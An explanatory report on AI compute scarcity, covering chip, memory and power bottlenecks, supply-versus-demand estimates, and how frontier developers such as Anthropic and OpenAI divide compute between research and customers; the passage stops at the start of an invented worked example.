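# What compute scarcity means for which tasks frontier AI is pointed at first

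## What compute is, and why there is not enough of it

Compute is the specialised chips that artificial intelligence runs on, together with the memory, electricity and buildings those chips need. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it to build AI models and run them. One model can write software, run experiments for AI researchers, help design a chip and read through the biology literature at the same time, because a company can start as many copies as it has hardware for. But according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. If there isn't enough compute to do all the work AI is capable of at once, which work comes first depends largely on how short the supply is and which part of it is short.

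### Terms and units

AI chips, also called accelerators, carry out many multiplications and additions in parallel. The leading families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. They differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Use over time is measured in chip-hours.

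The conversion counts only arithmetic, but a chip also fetches data from memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that counts all three. The choice of measure matters a good deal. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that the world's raw compute grew 2.6-fold over one year, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) grew 4.6-fold.

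Training means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model to do work. External inference serves customers, and internal inference is the company's own use of its models, including agents that do research. Experimental compute covers trial training runs and tests of ideas, but not the final training run of a released model. Experiments can use a very large amount of compute. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went neither to inference nor to final training runs.

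### The supply chain, from chip to power socket

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. But a finished chip needs parts from several industries, so output grows only as fast as the slowest of them.

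The first constraint on compute is chip fabrication. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designs them, and it depends on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $35.71 billion, up 35% from a year earlier, according to Best Practice AI's *Stanford Reveals China's AI Parity, TSMC Logs Record Revenues* (2026). Additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build, which is why *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on the build-out in 2026. However, the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, is not the tightest constraint within chip production. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia,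 Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, so they have room to outbid phone and laptop makers for more.

The same four designers have almost no room to increase their share of advanced packaging and memory. Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory into one unit, and the main process is called CoWoS. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast, stacked memory and the most expensive component of an AI chip. Most of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The four designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, so they can get much more only if factories increase production.

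Memory is probably the tighter of the two. Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the most binding constraint on AI chips in late 2025, and quotes a Micron executive who had seen no comparable gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that prices had risen for direct inputs to data centres such as memory chips. As late as October 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still treated memory shipments as the limit on how many chips the industry could make. Production has not stalled, however. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from a more powerful model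 of chip.

Finished chips need electricity. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Newer chips do more computation per watt, with Nvidia's B200 of 2024 doing roughly three times as much as the A100 of 2020, but companies install chips faster than efficiency improves, so total consumption rises. OpenAI is the only frontier developer (a company that builds the strongest models) to have published its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. On the supply side, Best Practice AI reports that 51 American utilities plan to spend $1.4 trillion over five years.

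The wait for a power connection varies by site, so sites that already have one are themselves scarce. On an empty parcel of land, the developer still has to secure a grid connection, permits, equipment and builders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded by spreading one 1.43-gigawatt programme over five sites with different developers, so that all five could be built in parallel.

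Construction has become faster. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count up to June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to get delivered hardware running and earning revenue in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025.

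Local opposition could undo some of this. In a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,000 American adults, cited in *The AI Mirror* (2026), 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% opposed it strongly. American opinion matters more than most because 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that a growing number of Democrats have proposed restrictions on where companies may build, a moratorium on construction, or both. These are only proposals for now, and a moratorium would delay sites due in 2028 more than those due in 2026.

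The remaining possible limit is money. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The largest piece, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, has agreed to absorb much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the biggest protected portion. Because investors lent the unprotected part too, Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

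The conclusion was sound in August but is slightly less secure now. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In December, McKay reported that OpenAI was having trouble closing a funding round even after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. In late 2026, then, memory and packaging limit the number of chips, and the availability of powered sites limits how soon those chips can be used. AI companies can still buy spare logic fabrication capacity, and there is some slack left in financing.

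### Supply against demand

Whether all this amounts to a shortage depends on demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply with demand, measuring both in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

To estimate the supply, the institute imagined Kimi K2.6 running on every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese model with a trillion weights that anyone may download. The 3.4 million chips, in racks of 72, provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole request at once, and their speed is limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. In the second, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Decoding is limited by memory speed, because for every token the chips must fetch the weights from memory again,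 along with stored data about the text so far (the KV cache).

Suppose that B users share a rack, and that each sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The arithmetic then takes 1.5 × B milliseconds in total and the memory traffic takes 869 + 0.5 × B. Since the rack can do both at once, a full cycle lasts as long as the slower of the two:

cycle time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

Up to about 869 users, each extra user adds to the rack's output, because one fetch of the weights serves all of them. Beyond that number, the arithmetic units are full, and another user only slows down the others. Adjusted for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, the theoretical output is somewhat above 600,000 tokens a second per rack. Real racks produce less. Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 after fitting its model to 111 test runs on actual hardware.

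The estimate of demand relies on proxies, and the most telling one is token use by software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If all those daily users used tokens at Meta's or Apple's rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

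| Request (tokens in : tokens out) | World capacity, end of 2025 (output tokens a second) | Capacity against the upper demand figure |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 : 1,000, ordinary use | 20 billion | 5 times demand |
| 25,000 : 1,000, typical coding agent | 6 billion | 1.5 times demand |
| 128,000 : 1,000, long agent session | 500 million | one eighth of demand |

At the end of 2025 there was plenty of inference compute for short questions, but there would have been too little for long agent sessions if engineers everywhere had taken them up. The growth rates are more worrying. Epoch AI estimates that supply is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process, about tenfold. At those rates the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year, and even the fivefold margin in the top row would be gone in about eighteen months.

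Epoch AI treats these numbers as rough. It does not know how large the models behind current demand are, and if smaller models become able to do the same jobs, demand for large ones will fall. The estimate understates supply by leaving out some 60% of the world's AI computing power, and overstates it by setting nothing aside for training and experiments. Later evidence is also mixed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that long, many-step agent work now dominates inference traffic, so the lower rows of the table have become the relevant ones. But Li measured 4.6-fold growth for this kind of work, which is faster than the 3.4-fold growth in the May estimate. The tenfold growth in demand was also extrapolated from a very good year.

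### How many agents the chips could run

We can also measure the same hardware in workers instead of tokens. Li and Bye started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-class chips that memory would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents one such chip can run at a time. Each agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Running day and night, agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. An agent runs 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, so each agent equals 4.2 employees and the estimate implies about 33 million to 170 million agents running at once.

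The estimate spans a fivefold range because the forecast of memory shipments and the number of agents per chip are both uncertain. The number of agents per chip is probably the larger source of doubt. It depends on the size of the model and on how much text each agent has to keep in memory, and the developers of the leading models disclose little about how those models are built. In the table above, longer requests cut capacity by a factor of forty with the model held fixed. The choice of model matters about as much. Using serving data for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, Li and Bye get 1.9 billion agents from the same chips, more than ten times the top of their range for the strongest models.

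The number at work will be smaller, since some chips will not yet have buildings to run in and many will be used to train models or run experiments. Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which would put 7 million to 34 million top-tier agents in paid work. At current prices, those agents would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold annually, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either customers will find far more for agents to do than the trend implies, or prices will fall, or part of the capacity will go to other work, including the companies' own. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be a glut.

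### Who uses the compute

The companies that build the strongest models do not use most of the world's AI compute. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which some 12 to 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million (10% to 15% of those in operation), Anthropic a million or more, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's total, but much of theirs ran advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, other firms' cloud services. If roughly half of their compute went to their frontier labs, the five developers together used less than half of the world's total. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud and internet companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly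 rent from such firms.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold a rising share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI gives the illustration of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years would be 20% × (4/3)^t, so it would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

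That growth cannot continue for long, mainly because of arithmetic rather than engineering. A company with a tenth of the world's compute can grow faster than total production by taking capacity from others, but a company with most of the compute can grow only as fast as production does. To keep quadrupling from there, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even after allowing for cheaper computation. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, growth in compute would slow but not stop, because even flat spending would enlarge the stock of chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

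Until then, the frontier developers' growth makes compute scarcer for others. Hourly GPU prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

### Evidence against a shortage

But in December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, from conversations with brokers, that some AI companies had rented more compute than they could use. According to McKay's account of the report, one of them is a well-known startup that has begun reselling compute even though its main business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. The same week, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*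 described a sudden excess of supply. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut the rent on its newer Nvidia chips from $15.50 to about $11.

Some of the details conflict. Parekh writes that Anthropic returned chips, while McKay describes it picking up SpaceX's spare capacity, presumably at a steep discount. Both could be true if they refer to different chips or different months.

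"Shortage" covers several situations that call for different evidence. In a physical shortage, no buyer can get more this year at any price because the factories have sold their output. High-bandwidth memory came close to this in late 2025. More often, capacity is available, but buyers who can't or won't pay the high price go without, as when GPU rents rose in the spring. Contracts can also fail to match demand. Companies commit to fixed quantities years ahead by guessing how much they will grow, and when they guess wrong, some have idle servers while others can't get enough. The market corrects this through resale, but not every idle server suits every buyer, because a startup's few spare racks are of little use to a developer that wants a hundred thousand chips on one site.

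If demand for compute had collapsed, rents would be falling everywhere. Several price indices had GPU rents roughly steady in early December, which led McKay to see the resales as a problem of allocation more than of demand. But the data come largely from smaller specialised clouds, so they are weak evidence about the large providers that dominate the market. McKay's reading also fits less well with the considerable fall in prices for multi-year rental contracts, and with recent measures of customers' spending on AI, which have stalled because tokens became cheaper and customers did not buy correspondingly more. Steady rents today and falling prices for the years ahead are what one would expect if compute is still scarce but buyers think it will become less so. The tenfold growth in demand that underlies the case for a crunch needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it for 2027.

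Companies would still have to choose among uses for their compute if it were less scarce. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* that in July 2026 Meta was already planning a cloud business to sell its excess compute. Once a company can rent out spare compute, every chip-hour it keeps for its own researchers costs it the rent someone else would have paid.

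## How AI companies split compute between research and customers

An AI company buys compute a year or more ahead, and the purchase is hard to reverse. It later divides that compute among research, its own staff and its customers, and it can change the split quickly. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described both steps in an interview when Claude Opus 4.7 was the company's newest model. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* is a transcript of the interview.

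### Buying capacity and dividing it

Rao spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute. Anthropic forecasts demand from the bottom up, estimates the compute it needs to keep its models at the frontier, and plans for a range of outcomes over the next one to two years. The range is wide because small differences in growth compound. A business that grows 10% a month is about three times as large after a year, and one that grows 15% a month is more than five times as large. Buying too much compute would put Anthropic out of business, according to Rao, while buying too little would leave it unable to serve its customers and cause its models to fall behind.

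The contracts run much longer than the forecasts. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. The filing lists $417 billion of compute deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Another $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. OpenAI also rents mostly on long contracts, so it keeps each year's chips as newer ones arrive, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

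A company can get capacity faster if someone else has already built it. 量子位's *硅谷AI现状* (2026), a Chinese article on the competition for compute, describes Anthropic's May 2026 agreement with SpaceX for more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits at the same time. Without such a deal, a company's total compute for a month is nearly fixed by the time the month begins, so research can get more only if customers or employees get less.

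Anthropic's managers meet often to divide the company's compute. Each team explains what it would do with the compute, and the group compares the expected returns. Rao called the process collaborative, and his interviewer had heard that the meetings were daily at one point. Rao said the company can adjust the division "on a relatively short time horizon" because it can easily move compute between uses, but he didn't say whether that means hours or weeks.

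The same chips can serve both research and customers. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs for model development, its employees' work and customers. It spent years building the software, which it calls an orchestration layer, that sends each task to a suitable chip. Some research also resembles serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a training method, a model attempts many tasks in a closed test environment and a scoring program rewards the good attempts. Rao described this as basically inference with a reward function, so chips that suit customers' requests also suit much of the training.

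AI companies can't switch all of their compute between research and customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Epoch AI points out that a developer may lack the operational control to move that capacity to research. A final training run is also inflexible because it occupies many chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Experiments are smaller and easier to postpone, so companies probably delay those when customers suddenly need more compute.

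### Measured splits

The earliest usable figures are for OpenAI in 2024, from documents that it shared with investors that September and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion of research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes 2024's research compute worth $2 billion. Because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute, compared with about $2 billion for inference.

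The two-year assumption matters little. R&D takes 69% of the total if the $1 billion is left as it stands, 74% with a two-year schedule and 77% with a three-year one. The documents are not fully reliable, since they included projections for the last quarter, but they fit what else is known. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and lost a lot of money, as one would expect of a company that spent more than $6 billion on compute.

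The figures for Anthropic in 2025 are less direct. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and Epoch AI takes this to be all of its R&D compute. For inference, Epoch AI started from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. The other 60%, or $2.7 billion, is its estimate for inference, which may be a little high because those costs can include things other than chips. Together the two figures come to $6.8 billion, which matches The Information's figure for Anthropic's total cloud spending. The match is only mildly reassuring, since all these numbers come from the same outlet. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

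The most reliable figures come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. OpenAI's reported cloud spending that year was $16.3 billion.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
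|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's research share fell by about a third in a year when its business grew quickly. The comparison between companies also suggests that the research share is smaller when a company has more business. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in its half-year and MiniMax had $53 million in its nine months, and a company with few customers needs little compute to serve them.

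OpenAI's R&D teams got more compute in 2025, even though a growing share went to customers. Spending on R&D compute rose by around 60%, and the increase in hardware was larger because computation became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If each year's split between R&D and customers also held on its last day, R&D had about 280,000 of them in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, roughly three times as many.

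The filing's totals limit how Anthropic could have split its compute in 2026. Forlini reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and had revenue of $11.6 billion, so all its compute, including research, cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue. In 2025, inference alone cost 60 cents. If R&D still took 60% of the compute, inference cost only about 19 cents per dollar of revenue, two thirds less than in 2025. If inference cost 30 cents, the R&D share was 38%.

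The research share has probably fallen at Anthropic too, though this is less certain than at OpenAI. Rao said that a new model is sometimes several times as efficient to serve as its predecessor, so a two-thirds fall in the relative cost of inference is possible.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, covers the share of AI research that AI does, the oversight of AI agents, and compute allocation. Anthropic chose compute allocation partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

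In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Their shares of the company's total compute were smaller. If R&D took 60% of the total, as in 2025, safety work had about 3.6% and AI-driven research about 7%. If R&D took 38%, the shares were 2.3% and 4.6%. Because the figures cover only one week, the start or end of one large training run could change every percentage. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can monitor these figures.

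### Why final training runs take so little

Most R&D compute does not go into the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. For the two Chinese companies they took R&D spending over a year from the share prospectuses, and compared it with the models that each company released about a quarter later. They then worked out what the final run of each model had cost:

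cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Outsiders don't know the exact utilisation or price, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for both.

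The rest of the money pays for research into how to do the final run. Researchers try ideas at several scales, generate synthetic data to train on, and train models the company never releases. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions and can't tell in advance which will work. Companies further behind can learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of the leading models, so they should need fewer experiments and have more money left for final runs.

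MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Even MiniMax's fit is uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated final-run spending is a guess about one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the Hailuo experiments.

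The evidence that final training runs take a minority of R&D compute is much stronger than the evidence for differences between companies. If GPT-4.5 had used 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour, the top of each of Epoch AI's ranges, its final run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle between runs, during debugging and after failures, while engineers take care to keep the hardware busy throughout a final run.

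A company that moves compute from research to customers is therefore mostly giving up experiments. The published cost of training a famous model is also a poor guide to what its developer spends on research.

### Rao's minimum

When asked whether research, internal use and customers each get about a third of Anthropic's compute, Rao did not give the actual split. But he said "there's a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if that makes customers harder to serve or forces the company to do "kind of unnatural things". Anthropic keeps to this minimum because Rao expects very high returns from having the best model.

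The transcript confirms that Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the company reserves a minimum level of compute for model development. He treated the compute that employees use for their daily work as a separate item, and said only that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling that capacity to customers instead. He didn't say how large the minimum is, or whether it is an amount or a percentage.

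In a fast-growing company, a minimum for research compute is much easier to meet if it is a fixed amount rather than a percentage. Anthropic's R&D compute cost about $1 billion a quarter in 2025. If that amount were the minimum, Anthropic could have met it in the second quarter of 2026 with 18% of its compute. If the minimum were 60% of all compute, Anthropic would have had to spend $3.4 billion on R&D compute that quarter. A company that never goes below a fixed minimum for research can therefore still give most of its new compute to customers.

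Rao was speaking as an executive of a company that needed investors, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that the rule has made a difference. There is some evidence that customers didn't get enough compute. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the service through which developers use Anthropic's models was available 98.95% of the time, against an industry standard of 99.99%. Over a year, that would be 92 hours of downtime instead of 53 minutes. Some business customers left for OpenAI. The outages are consistent with Anthropic putting research ahead of customers, but software faults and underestimates of demand also cause outages.

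### Disputes at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

At Google, executives seem to decide case by case, and some of the disputes have become public. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher who had left to start his own company. Less than two years later, Shazeer wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. As far as the article reports, the compute did not go to customers, so the dispute is mainly evidence that researchers compete with one another for research's share of compute.

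Google's researchers also compete with customers for compute. Google Cloud rents the company's TPUs to other companies, and Google DeepMind uses them to build the Gemini models. On August 6, 2026, Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now has the final say on its major decisions. 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says that Google Cloud executives expected the change to ease the conflict between the two groups over a limited number of TPUs. Reuters spoke to seven people who knew about Gemini's development.

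Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also takes part in these decisions. Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported that Brin had urged key AI staff to go "all in" on Gemini to catch up with rivals. According to 智东西's summary, he also pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. 量子位 adds that Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he considers important, and that Hassabis had long complained of having too little. These accounts rest on unnamed sources and reached the Chinese outlets second-hand. If they are right, Google has no rule like Rao's that settles such conflicts in advance, and a powerful individual can decide where part of the compute goes.

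OpenAI's best-known reallocation of compute was between products. It closed Sora, its video generation app, to free compute for coding and business products, according to The Decoder. Between October and March, OpenAI's token usage rose from 6 billion to 15 billion a minute. Sora's closure moved compute from some customers to others, and Shazeer's team lost compute to another project, so neither case shows how a company weighs research against customers overall. The annual figures are better evidence. OpenAI's R&D share fell from 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025, so the company did not have a policy of keeping research at its 2024 share.

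Outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's fleet goes to its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range from 606,000 to 1.64 million. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind, from 1 million to 2.5 million, is wide for the same reason. These totals combine research and serving, so they don't show the split within either lab.

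Meta has also been both short of compute and asked to sell it. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Google had limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded its capacity, and that Meta had told its staff to use fewer tokens. According to 量子位, Meta later refused a request from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to buy compute. Yet Meta was already planning to rent out spare capacity in July. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents part of its data centres to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI lab.

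The evidence on Microsoft is almost all about serving. It owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, and it separately runs OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI estimates that hosting those models takes Microsoft up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI has in its fleet. Microsoft also supplies Anthropic, as do Amazon and Google. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", which would shrink the total that Anthropic has to divide between research and customers.

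### Accounting problems

The table gives the splits in dollars, but a dollar buys more computation at some companies than at others. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, but a leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at the end of the year at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it uses many Trainium and TPU chips that cost less than Nvidia's, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI may also have overestimated Anthropic's capacity. The price of computation can also vary within a company. If Anthropic trained mostly on cheap chips and served customers on expensive ones, research would take a larger share of its chip-hours than of its spending.

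Sales through other companies' clouds distort the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts all the revenue. When a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI counted 20% of the revenue and paid for none of the compute. Anthropic's inference figure therefore includes the compute for these cloud sales, while OpenAI's excludes it.

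A rough correction widens the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's R&D shares. Epoch AI estimates that Claude on other companies' clouds took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Excluding it raises Anthropic's R&D share from 60% to 67%. Epoch AI's upper estimate for Microsoft's hosting is a quarter of OpenAI's compute, and adding that lowers OpenAI's R&D share from 50% to 40%. Whether to count this compute depends on the question, because it serves customers but was never available for research if the developer can't move it.

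"R&D" is the most loosely defined category. It includes experiments and final training runs, and probably also much of the work that AI agents do inside the company. Rao named three uses of compute, but the published splits have only two, so employees' use must be counted in one or the other. An employee may use Claude to write training code, fix the billing system or draft a contract, and only the first is research on AI. The 12% that Anthropic reported for AI-driven research doesn't show where the other two are counted. Labels can also conflict between companies. When Meta's engineers use Gemini to build Meta's own models, Google records the compute as external inference, although it serves Meta's research.

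Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, divide compute more finely in an invented company report, with separate entries for serving customers, classifiers that screen requests for misuse, R&D that improves capabilities, other R&D and idle chips. They also mark the customer traffic that the company later trains on, which is both serving and research. But more categories mean more boundaries to dispute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for perfect classification. They would count doubtful work as capabilities research, partly because a company under a limit would have a reason to relabel it.

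## What makes one use of scarce compute worth more than another

To divide its compute well, a company has to compare what one more chip would add in each use, which can differ greatly from the use's total value. Serving customers may bring in all of a company's revenue, but if customers already get nearly all the compute they would pay for, another thousand chips will earn little there. If chips would add more to research, the company gains by moving some of them. As it moves more, it runs less promising experiments and turns away better customers, until one more chip would add the same value for the company in either use. Economists call that value the shadow price of compute.

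Market rents give a rough idea of shadow prices, which don't appear in company accounts. A company that values another chip at more than the market rent should rent more chips, and one that values it at less should rent some out. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at significantly higher prices than it paid for similar compute under its multi-year contracts. That was about half of its compute spending that quarter, and the main reason a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. Anthropic presumably expected those chips to be worth the higher price. But we can't tell from the purchase which use was short of compute, since chips rented for customers free other chips for research.

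### A worked example

The company in this illustration is invented, and so are its numbers. It gives x thousand chips to research and y thousand to serving customers, and it values the result, in millions of dollars a month, at

50·ln(x − 20) + 50·ln(y)

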